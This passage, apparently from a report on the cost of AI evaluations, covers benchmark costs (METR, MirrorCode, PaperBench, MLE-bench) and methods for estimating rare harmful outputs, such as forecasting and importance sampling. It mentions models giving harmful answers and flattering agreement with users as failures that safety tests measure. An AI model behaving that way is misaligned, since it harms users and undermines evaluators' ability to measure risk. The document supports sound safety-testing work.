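The 16-hour notice refers to the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. METR has since published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kinniment and colleagues still say capabilities are getting harder to measure.

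The update also includes more open-ended tasks, some of which take more work to grade. In one, models design new evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. An automated test can grade a thousand bug fixes overnight, but scoring a thousand evaluation designs would take researchers a great deal of time.

Evaluators can also have little time to test a model. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to it for ten business days and tested it on five tasks.

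### How tokens rise with human time

If evaluators add longer tasks, each run will need more tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens needed grows as a power of the time a task takes a person, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, based on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own security tasks. As a rough illustration, AISI gives thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week.

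The round figures don't fit the exponent well. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so under the power law tokens should rise at most 60-fold, but going from thousands to millions suggests a thousandfold rise. A 40-hour week should likewise need at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour. Reading "thousands" and "millions" loosely closes part of the gap, but billions for a week is still hard to reach.

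The difference has a large effect on the cost of an evaluation. The table below gives the cost of 1,000 runs at $1 per million tokens, slightly more than AISI paid with well-cached Claude models. It uses the lowest value of each round figure (one thousand, one million and one billion tokens) and starts the power law from one million tokens for a one-hour task.

| Human time | Tokens per run, round figures | Cost of 1,000 runs | Tokens per run, power law | Cost of 1,000 runs |
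|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,000 | $1 | 17,000–57,000 | $17–$57 |
| 1 hour | 1 million | $1,000 | 1 million | $1,000 |
| 8 hours | – | – | 4–8 million | $4,300–$8,000 |
| 40 hours | 1 billion | $1 million | 13–40 million | $13,000–$40,000 |

Most evaluators could not afford a thousand runs of a week-long task if they cost $1 million in total, but many could if they cost $40,000. The token estimates can be checked against The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. For a task of that length, the power law gives 8 to 20 million tokens, which is too low, but a curve through the round figures gives about 270 million.

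The power law probably understates the cost of long tasks. It covers only tasks that some agent solved within its token limit, so it leaves out the most expensive successes, most of which would be on long tasks. It also describes the cheapest success by any of 11 models on the security tasks and any of 20 models on METR's tasks. A typical run costs more, and a failed run may continue until it reaches the token limit.

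Even so, tokens may not be the largest cost of a long task. Six runs of a 40-hour task cost between about $80 and $240 under the power law, or $6,000 with the round figures. Timing three engineers on the same task at $120 an hour costs $14,400 if all three succeed. METR can reuse the human times for every later model, but it has to pay for them before it can place the task on the scale.

### MirrorCode: runs that last for days

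The longest runs so far come from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that METR developed with the research group Epoch AI. An agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. It can run the original program, read its documentation and try some example tests, but it has no internet access. The rebuilt program passes only if its output matches the original exactly on every test. About a third of the tests are hidden, so the agent can't succeed by storing the expected answers in a table.

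One of the 25 programs is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. It passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI treats as near-perfect though not strictly a solution. At $1 per million tokens, $251 buys about 250 million tokens. The power law gives 21 to 680 million tokens for a task of 2 to 17 working weeks, while the round figures give billions.

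A run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Many other software benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 per task, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days, which would have been too short for a 19-day run.

The original study generally allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt, except on the largest programs. The current Epoch AI leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. It uses 15 programs, each in two programming languages, and runs each of these 30 tasks three times, for 90 attempts per model. If every attempt used all its tokens at $1 per million, testing one model would cost $900,000.

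The time limit makes that unlikely. The gotree run cost about $18 an hour. At that rate, seven days would cost about $3,000, well short of the $10,000 price of 10 billion tokens. Ninety attempts of that length would cost about $270,000. If each instead cost as much as the gotree run, the total would be about $22,600, a little over half the cost of HAL's 21,730 rollouts.

Ninety attempts still leave a wide margin of error, because they cover only 15 programs. When the average success rate is near 50%, its standard error can be as high as 13 percentage points.

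The programs are also open-source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that showed some. This suggests that memorisation doesn't explain most of the successes, though Epoch AI doesn't rule out that it helped. MirrorCode hasn't solved METR's shortage of long tasks. The reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat* described MirrorCode's tasks as less representative of the existing suite.

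### Falling prices and rising bills

If tokens keep getting cheaper, the cost of long runs might seem like a temporary problem. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tested this with data from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens that models had used on three benchmarks by the prices at the time, then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed:

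log(cost) = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × time

The score term (on a scale that stretches out values near 0 and 100%) controls for differences in performance, so b₂ measures only the change in price. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year.

The evidence for falling prices is weakest for agents. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price fell by an estimated factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On SWE-bench Verified, the only agent benchmark of the three, the estimate was 4.7, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 32. A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the agent data are compatible with no fall.

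Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best-scoring model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. This can happen even as the cost of reaching a given score falls. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the new best model uses a hundred times as much of it to gain the last few points, reaching the old score becomes ten times cheaper, while running the new model costs ten times as much. Across all the models in the study, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. The average for SWE-bench Verified was roughly constant, though running it on some models cost thousands of dollars.

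Falling token prices make it cheaper to check whether some model can match last year's best score. They help much less with most safety evaluations, which test the newest models.

### What an hour of agent work costs

The philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) whether METR's lengthening horizons came partly from higher spending. He divided a model's cost for a task at its 50% horizon by the hours the task would take a person, which gives an hourly rate comparable to a wage.

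Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against cost rather than METR's total spending, because METR told him that it runs models until their performance has levelled off and doesn't worry about going too far beyond that point. For each model, he found the budget with the lowest hourly rate (cost divided by time horizon), which he calls the sweet spot. Beyond that budget, extending the horizon by 1% raises the cost by more than 1%. He places the saturation point where a 1% longer horizon costs 10% more.

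At the task lengths where their hourly cost was lowest, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer. They cost much more on tasks near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 24 times as much ($240 instead of $10). At its full time horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour.

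Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord regards this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. However, the chart included few models. METR also estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models, so Ord suspects that the costs shown for those models may be several times too high.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that the cost of agents relative to human labour has not risen. The cost of each run could still have risen a lot, because an agent that spends three times as much on a task three times as long costs the same fraction of what a person would. Ord makes the same point, so the dispute is about whether spending has grown faster than the time horizon.

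The gotree run fits Redwood's view better. It cost $251 for a task that would take a person 2 to 17 weeks, or $0.37 to $3.14 per human hour, even though the task is dozens of times longer than those on Ord's chart. But Epoch AI chose gotree as an example of success, and MirrorCode gives agents an unusually exact specification. Opus 4.7 may also have been well short of its limit. GPT-5's hourly cost rose steeply as it approached its limit, so this one success can't show whether costs at the limit are rising.

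For an evaluator, the dispute matters less than it does for an employer, because

cost of a run = hourly rate × human hours

An evaluator who pays for a longer task still gets only one success or failure from it, while an employer gets more work done. Newsroom America reports that METR's horizons have doubled every four months, which makes them eight times as long after a year. The table below shows how the cost of a $10 run could change over that year under different assumptions.

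| What the evaluator runs a year later | Hourly rate | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| The same task, with the cheapest model that matches the old score | falls 5 to 10 times | $1–$2 |
| A task at the new horizon, with the newest model | unchanged, as Redwood argues | $80 |
| A task at the new horizon, with the newest model | doubles, in line with Ord's concern | $160 |

The $80 and $160 are 8-fold and 16-fold increases, both within the 3- to 18-fold range that Gundlach and colleagues found for the best models. The agreement is only rough, because they measured higher scores on fixed benchmarks rather than longer tasks. Falling prices therefore make old evaluations cheap to repeat, but if Redwood is right, the cost of new evaluations at the frontier still rises in step with the horizon.

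### Prices in late 2026

Ordinary programming tasks are still cheap. VentureBeat planted five kinds of bug in a real program of about 8,400 lines and gave four models three attempts at each, with a limit of 70 tool calls per attempt. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports the results. The last column scales these results up to 1,000 attempts.

| Model | Passed, of 15 | Total cost | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | 1,000 attempts |
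|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | $89 | $5.93 | $8.90 | $5,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | $29 | $1.93 | $3.22 | $1,930 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 | $10 | $0.67 | $2.00 | $670 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | $1 | $0.07 | $0.25 | $67 |

The difference between ten successes and nine could easily be due to chance, so the test gives no reason to prefer Fable 5.2, which cost three times as much. When VentureBeat raised the limit to 100 tool calls, Opus 5.5 passed ten attempts for about $33. That was only $4 more than under the lower limit, probably because most attempts finished before reaching either limit.

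The prices for the two Claude models are close to what earlier agents cost on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but the similarity is consistent with the flat SWE-bench costs reported in *The Price of Progress*. An evaluator can still run a thousand attempts at ordinary bugs for a few thousand dollars. A thousand runs at the price of the gotree run would cost $251,000, and a thousand at the price of the 19-day run would cost $2.6 million.

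Some users already spend far more than a typical evaluation allows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. The top 10% used at least $23,000 a day. These sums cover many tasks, so they don't translate directly into a budget for one rollout. But an evaluator who caps each rollout at $10 can't assume that these users will stop at $10 on a task.

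## PaperBench and MLE-bench: attempts that need GPUs and costly grading

In nearly all the evaluations so far, tokens were the main expense of a rollout. An agent that does machine-learning research also has to train models, so it needs a GPU for as long as it works. Its output may be a whole research project, which takes far more effort to grade than a bug fix. The environment and the grading can therefore make up much of the cost, though they were minor expenses for most of the agents so far. OpenAI researchers built two such benchmarks, PaperBench and MLE-bench, and published enough detail to price tokens, GPUs and grading separately.

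### MLE-bench: 1,800 GPU-hours a pass

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The agent trains its own models and submits predictions. Grading costs almost nothing because a program compares the agent's score with those of the human entrants and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal if the agent ranks high enough.

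Each MLE-bench attempt can last 24 hours on one Nvidia A10 GPU, so a pass through all 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours. A pass with o1-preview, a leading model in 2024, also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the total at about $5,500, of which $2,700 is GPU rental at $1.50 an hour. That averages about $73 per attempt, split almost evenly between tokens and GPU rental.

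Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o 36 times on every competition. These runs took up to 64,800 GPU-hours, which is more than seven years on a single GPU and would cost about $97,000 at the same rental price. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.7%, with a standard error of 0.5 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was run only three times on each competition, and its medal rate of 7.6% had a standard error of 1.8 points.

GPT-4o's medal rate rose slightly, to 11.8%, when it had 100 hours per competition. With six separate 24-hour attempts, or 144 hours in total, it won at least one medal in 17.0% of competitions, but this counts the best attempt, which a user might not be able to identify. The GPU made no detectable difference to the medal rate, which was 9.1% without one and 10.2% with two. The half of the bill spent on the GPU may therefore have been unnecessary for GPT-4o, but this probably isn't true for newer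 agents that can make better use of the hardware.

### PaperBench: 416 criteria per paper

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. The agent had up to 12 hours and one A10 GPU. The evaluators then ran its code on a clean machine, and a judge model checked the outcome against a list of criteria written with one of the original paper's authors. The 20 lists contain 8,316 criteria, an average of 416 per paper.

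A 12-hour attempt at one PaperBench paper with OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 in tokens, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. GPUs at $1.50 an hour add only $360 to that total. Grading with o3-mini as the judge cost $66 per attempt, or $1,320 for all 20, which brings the cost of attempting every paper once to about $9,700.

Grading was expensive because the judge considered each criterion separately and reread the paper and the relevant files each time. It read about 50 million tokens per attempt, as many as AISI allowed for an entire rollout in its March study. With o1 as the judge, grading an attempt cost about $830, twice as much as the attempt itself. On submissions that people had already graded, o1 was hardly more accurate than the cheaper o3-mini, with an F1 score of 0.84 compared with 0.83. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false passes and missed passes.

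Human graders would cost even more. Starace and colleagues estimate 12 hours of expert work per attempt at $100 an hour, which comes to $1,200 per attempt and $24,000 per pass.

The $400 price is for a scaffold that made o1 work for the full 12 hours. When o1 could stop at any time, it often stopped early and scored 13.2%, compared with 24.4% when it had to continue. Tripling the limit to 36 hours raised o1's score only to 26.0%.

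### What newer runs cost

Newer models have made PaperBench attempts much cheaper, but not the grading. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on PaperBench, including its own system, AiScientist, and allowed 24 hours per paper. Grading the attempts at 20 papers with GPT-5.4 cost about $832. The table leaves out GPU rental.

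| | o1 (2025) | GPT-5.5 in Codex (2026) | AiScientist with GLM-5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's tokens, per paper | $400 | $33 | $12 |
| Grading, per paper | $66 | $42 | $42 |
| Total for 20 papers | $9,320 | $1,493 | $1,076 |
| Grading's share | 14% | 56% | 77% |
| Average score | 24.4% | 29.5% | 33.7% |

The scores are only roughly comparable between years because the judges differ. The agent's tokens cost a twelfth as much for GPT-5.5 as for o1, while the cost of grading fell by little more than a third. Chen and colleagues write that the cost of grading, not of the attempts, "materially limits" repeated evaluation.

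Running a leading model on MLE-bench has become more expensive. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports spending $38,370 on model use for one pass with Claude Opus 4.8, or $512 per competition. That is almost 14 times the token cost of o1-preview, though Opus 4.8 won medals in 73.3% of competitions and o1-preview in 16.9%. The paper's own system, which used the inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost $3,054 and won 60 medals, compared with 55 for Opus 4.8, but that difference could be due to chance.

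Neither total includes the cost of GPUs. Li and colleagues used H100s, which rent for roughly $2 to $3 an hour according to *GISTBench* (2026). If each competition occupied one H100 for 24 hours, one pass through the benchmark would add $3,600 to $5,400, more than the token bill for the DeepSeek system. *ScienceFlow* (2026) also leaves accelerators out of its MLE-bench costs, and when a run wins a medal, it counts only the spending up to the first one. Such figures understate the cost of repeating the evaluation.

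### What the cheaper versions leave out

Starace and colleagues released a cheaper version of their benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the judge reads the agent's code but nobody runs it. This removes the need for a GPU and cuts grading to about $10 per paper. They expected attempts to take half as long, which would bring the cost of one pass over the benchmark to about $4,200.

Code-Dev, the cheaper version, grades only the writing of code, not whether the code works. This is the part o1 did best on. On the full benchmark, o1 earned 43% of the credit for writing code, 4.5% of the credit for running it successfully, and none for matching the papers' results. Code-Dev scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with full scores, so they account for less than a quarter of the variation in full scores.

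The judge can also save money by grading whole groups of criteria at once. In a preliminary test on one submission, this cut the cost of grading tenfold and changed the score only slightly, but Starace and colleagues also saw cases where it worked badly. Even when the total score is about right, the evaluator learns less about which steps failed.

Evaluators usually save compute on MLE-bench by running only the 22 easiest competitions, known as MLE-bench Lite. A pass takes 528 GPU-hours instead of 1,800. An experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to any of these 22 in under two hours, not counting training time, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent would do on harder work. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) also cut the time limit from 24 hours to 12. Its agent won medals in 17 of the 22 competitions, close to the best agents given 24 hours, but with so few competitions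 the standard error is about 9 percentage points.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is a benchmark designed around a small budget. An agent receives the code and data from a recent paper, without the paper's new method, and has to invent a method that beats the earlier ones. It gets $10 of model use, 12 hours and one GPU for each attempt. In the main experiment, an agent built on GPT-5 attempted each of five tasks three times and beat the earlier methods in one of the 15 attempts.

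The attempts used an average of $4.31, so the $10 limit often didn't constrain them. When Garikaparthi and colleagues continued the best attempt on each task with another $10 and 12 hours, the agent mostly repeated similar experiments and the results didn't improve. This is decent evidence that the cap was high enough for GPT-5, but a newer model might use the extra time better.

The low price mainly limited ResearchGym's coverage. The group started with 1,387 papers and excluded those that needed more than 24 GB of GPU memory, among other filters, so ResearchGym doesn't test whether an agent can do research that involves training large models. Five tasks are also too few for a precise success rate. One success in 15 attempts would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 32%, even if the attempts were all independent.

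### Grading can be costly without GPUs

In *LongSearchEval*, Liu, Li and Tan (2026) gave 16 models 100 web-research tasks each, for 1,600 rollouts. They estimate that the rollouts cost $1,812 and the grading cost $1,131, which was 38% of the total. That is $1.13 per rollout for the search and $0.71 for grading.

About $677 of the grading cost paid for a model to check each answer against the webpages the agent had cited. The other $454 paid for two judges, and a third call when they disagreed, to search the steps for material related to the wrong answers. An evaluator who wants only a score could skip the second stage, which would reduce grading to 27% of the total cost.

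Grading's share of the bill was probably higher than 38%, because the estimate for the rollouts assumes that the agents re-sent their whole history at full price. If they had read nine tenths of it from a cache at a tenth of the price, the rollouts would have cost about $500. Caching would have saved less on grading, because the judges' output alone cost over $600. Grading would then have made up more than half of the bill.

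*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports a similar split between rollout and judging costs for agents that operate ordinary computer programs. With Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, 184 rollouts cost about $260 and judging them cost about $120. In GISTBench, which tests how well models infer people's interests, the judge needs about 760 H100-hours per evaluation, worth roughly $1,500 to $2,300. That cost is the same for every model tested, including cheaper ones.

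### If tokens cost a tenth as much

*ReproBAIT* (2026), in which agents try to rebuild AI tools for biology, reports token and GPU costs separately. An average attempt cost $10.32 for tokens and $10.74 for about 6.6 hours of GPU time, or $21.06 in total, so free tokens would cut the cost by only about half.

The table shows how a tenfold fall in token prices would affect this example and the earlier ones if GPU rental prices and wages stayed the same. The lower token prices apply to model judges as well as agents.

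| Evaluation | Agent's tokens | GPUs | Grading | Total | Total with tokens at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, one pass with o1-preview | $2,800 | $2,700 | – | $5,500 | $2,980 |
| PaperBench, one pass with o1, model as judge | $8,000 | $360 | $1,320 | $9,680 | $1,292 |
| PaperBench, one pass with o1, human graders | $8,000 | $360 | $24,000 | $32,360 | $25,160 |
| ReproBAIT, one attempt | $10.32 | $10.74 | – | $21.06 | $11.77 |

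PaperBench with a model as judge would become 87% cheaper, so needing a GPU doesn't by itself keep an evaluation expensive. The cost of MLE-bench and ReproBAIT would fall by a little under half, and that of PaperBench with human graders by less than a quarter. If tokens then became free, the remaining bill for each of those three would fall by less than a tenth. The bill for PaperBench with a model as judge would fall by another 72%, because tokens for the agent and the judge would make up $932 of the remaining $1,292.

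### How hours limit repeats

Cheaper tokens also don't make a model train faster. If an evaluator has G GPUs for D days, and each of n tasks occupies one GPU for d days, the number of complete passes is

G × D / (n × d)

With eight GPUs and two weeks, an evaluator can run MLE-bench about one and a half times. Three passes would take four weeks on the same eight GPUs, or two weeks on 17. If more GPUs are available, using them shortens the wait without raising the rental bill, but the run can't finish faster than a single attempt, which takes 24 hours. Limited access to the model can also hold up an evaluation. Starace and colleagues had to abandon a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Anthropic limited how fast they could send requests.

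These limits keep studies small. *AppliedScientist* (2026) tested a system that revises research papers, at about $65 and nine GPU-hours per paper, and the budget allowed 30 papers. Testing 100 would have cut the standard error by about 45%, but it would have cost about $6,500 and taken about 900 GPU-hours.

Longer attempts leave fewer GPU-hours for repeats. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 70.7% of MLE-bench competitions with 24 hours each and 76.0% with 48, with one run at each time limit. The difference is four medals, which is weak evidence that the extra day helped. Running every competition for 48 hours can take 3,600 GPU-hours, enough to run them all twice for 24 hours, which would have shown how much the medal count varies by chance.

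An evaluator who can run only a few attempts can learn more from each one by using a finer score. *MLE-World* (2026) ran each agent three times on each of 17 MLE-bench competitions, so a single attempt could move an agent's gold-medal rate by 2 points. Twelve competitions produced no gold medals. One agent had twice the gold rate of another, but with only six medals (11.8%) against three (5.9%). The agent with fewer golds submitted valid solutions more often and placed 10 percentile points higher on average. The study therefore bases its conclusions on average placing, which reflects progress even in competitions where no agent wins a medal.

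## Estimating failures that occur once in a million rollouts

A failure can be too rare to show up in testing and still happen many times a day in use. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million interactions. An evaluator who runs 10,000 rollouts has a 99% chance of never seeing it, but a service with a billion interactions a day will produce it about a thousand times daily. ChatGPT alone handles over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026).

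A model that fails on average once in a million rollouts might have a one-in-a-million risk on every query, or a one-in-a-thousand risk on one query in a thousand and no risk on the rest. If a few queries account for the risk, an evaluator can look for them and extrapolate, but if all queries are equally risky, the evaluator has to measure a tiny probability directly.

### What plain sampling costs

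By the rule of three, a failure that occurs once in a million rollouts has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in three million. Measuring its rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million rollouts.

| Price per rollout | 3 million rollouts, to see at least one failure | 100 million rollouts, for a standard error of 10% of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $30,000 | $1 million |
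| $2 | $6 million | $200 million |
| $10 | $30 million | $1 billion |
| $200 | $600 million | $20 billion |

A large developer could pay for three million short answers, especially at a batch discount, though a judge model would add to the cost. No evaluator will pay for three million agent rollouts at $10 each. For rarer failures, even short answers become too expensive. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that measuring a rate of one in a billion with the same 10% error takes about 100 billion plain rollouts, which would cost $1 billion at a cent each.

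### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

One way to use fewer rollouts is to measure more than whether each query produced a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get a harmless answer in a test, but if their elicitation probabilities are 2% and one in a billion, those probabilities show that the first query is a warning the test missed.

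Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, then asked how the highest elicitation probability grows as a model receives more queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. A company that expects n queries can expect the riskiest of them to be somewhere near Q(n). They found that, for large n, Q(n) roughly follows a power law:

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

The evaluator fits the constants C and k to the ten riskiest queries in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to forecast floods.

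Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a Q(100) of one in a million and a Q(1,000) of one in 10,000. The base-10 value of −log Q falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the power law, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, although the worst query in the test probably fails only about once in 10,000 tries.

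To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used a small set of queries to forecast the risk from the worst query in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the set sizes and models they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, but many of the probabilities were so small that even a large relative error made no practical difference, and the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points.

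In a safety test, underestimates are worse than overestimates. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries rather than the riskiest ten.

The riskiest query isn't all that matters, because small risks add up. If a model answers each of n queries once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

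where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. Jones and colleagues found that this total could be high even when no single query was very risky. Their forecasts of it from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Most of these tests needed little compute because they didn't sample any answers. The group calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model but ignores other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer with a telltale keyword. That is at least a million answers, which would cost at least $10,000 at a cent each. The average error was a factor of only 1.5. But with 100 answers per query, an evaluator can't distinguish an elicitation probability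 of one in 10,000 from zero, so this approach works only if some queries in the test have fairly high elicitation probabilities.

The forecasts can also help an evaluator spend a fixed budget. Jones and colleagues considered a search for the riskiest query, in which the same money could buy many queries from a cheap model or a few from a model that cost 10 to 100 times as much. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, only a little better than the 54% from always making the more common choice. When the results of the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

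None of the tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use means extrapolating by six orders, and nobody can check the result by plain sampling before release. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. A developer can come close to meeting this assumption by replaying past conversations, as OpenAI has done to measure failure rates. But people who want to misuse a model will change their queries once the old ones stop working.

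### Importance sampling

Forecasting depends on measuring elicitation probabilities, and plain sampling measures small ones poorly. Importance sampling draws answers from a different model in which the failure is common, such as a less safe variant of the model under test, and then weights them to correct for the difference between the models.

Write p(y) for the probability that the tested model gives the answer y, and q(y) for the probability that the variant gives it. The tested model's failure rate is the sum of p(y) over all the answers that count as failures. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

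failure rate = Σ p(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)]

The right-hand side is an average over the variant's answers. The evaluator can therefore sample N answers from the variant, give each failing answer yᵢ a weight of p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ), give each harmless answer a weight of zero, and take the average:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ), summed over the failing answers

Suppose the variant fails half the time, and each failing answer is 500,000 times as likely to come from the variant as from the tested model. Of 100 answers sampled from the variant, about 50 fail, and each failure gets a weight of 1/500,000. The weights add up to about 1/10,000, and dividing by the 100 answers gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million. The standard error is 10% of that rate. Plain sampling would need 100 million rollouts to be as precise.

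In practice the weights are never all equal, and a few large ones can make the estimate very inaccurate. Suppose half of the tested model's failures are of a kind that the variant produces only once in 100,000 answers. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers from the variant has a 99% chance of seeing none of these, and will then report about half the true rate. In the other 1% of cases, one such answer has so large a weight that it raises the estimate to about 50 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but an evaluator usually runs the method only once.

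The evaluator also needs both models' probabilities for every token in the answer. Developers have these for their own models, and anyone can calculate them for an open-weight model. An outside tester who sees only a closed model's output text can't use importance sampling in this form.

### What importance sampling has achieved

The first systematic tests, in Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), used language models of one, two and four layers, much smaller than any chatbot. The inputs were random strings of tokens, and they were the only source of randomness because the models always output their most likely next token. The rare event was the model outputting a particular token, with a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

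Each method had a budget of roughly 65,000 passes through the model. With that budget, plain sampling would nearly always estimate the probability as zero. Importance sampling concentrated on inputs that made the target token more likely, then reweighted them to correct for oversampling. It beat an approach that fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and estimates the rare event's probability from the distribution's tail. Both beat plain sampling.

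The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that a filter could block a single dangerous token. The failures people worry about involve long passages of text or a series of actions. The paper also describes a case where importance sampling can't work. If a model scrambled its input with a cryptographic hash, nobody could find an input that produced a given output, even though the probability of that output would be easy to work out in theory.

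Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that for the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. This is a bad failure for a safety test because it looks the same as a clean result.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers from chat models. They first gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests to show how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure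 rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Those 10,000 answers per request come to 3.13 million per model. With importance sampling, Angell and colleagues matched those estimates using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The gain was larger for rarer failures, such as flattering agreement with the user, than for more common ones, such as invented facts.

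If a request's true failure rate is one in 10,000, then 10,000 plain answers contain one failure on average, and often none. The reference values are therefore very rough for the rarest failures, so the comparison can't confirm much about them, even though a cheaper method would be most useful there.

A precise estimate for one wording of a request may not be very useful anyway. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. Some rewordings changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. An evaluator who wants to estimate risk in real use should therefore spread the budget over many wordings, and importance sampling helps by reducing the compute each wording needs.

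The group also used these estimates in a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues. They used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst risk among the rest, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both sets, which makes the task easier than forecasting the risk from new requests.

The largest gains so far are for even rarer events. Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events that involved a single target word and were rarer than one in 10 million, their version of importance sampling was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computing time to prepare the second model. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for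 such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across events. Such estimates are crude by ordinary standards, but they can distinguish a risk of one in 10 million from one in 10,000.

Yang and colleagues mostly used events such as a particular word appearing in the output, because the model's token probabilities then give an accurate estimate of the true probability. Few real failures are so easy to define. The result is good evidence that the statistics can work for events far too rare to measure by plain sampling, but much weaker evidence that they would work for a failure only a judge model can recognise.

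### Extrapolating from a less safe model

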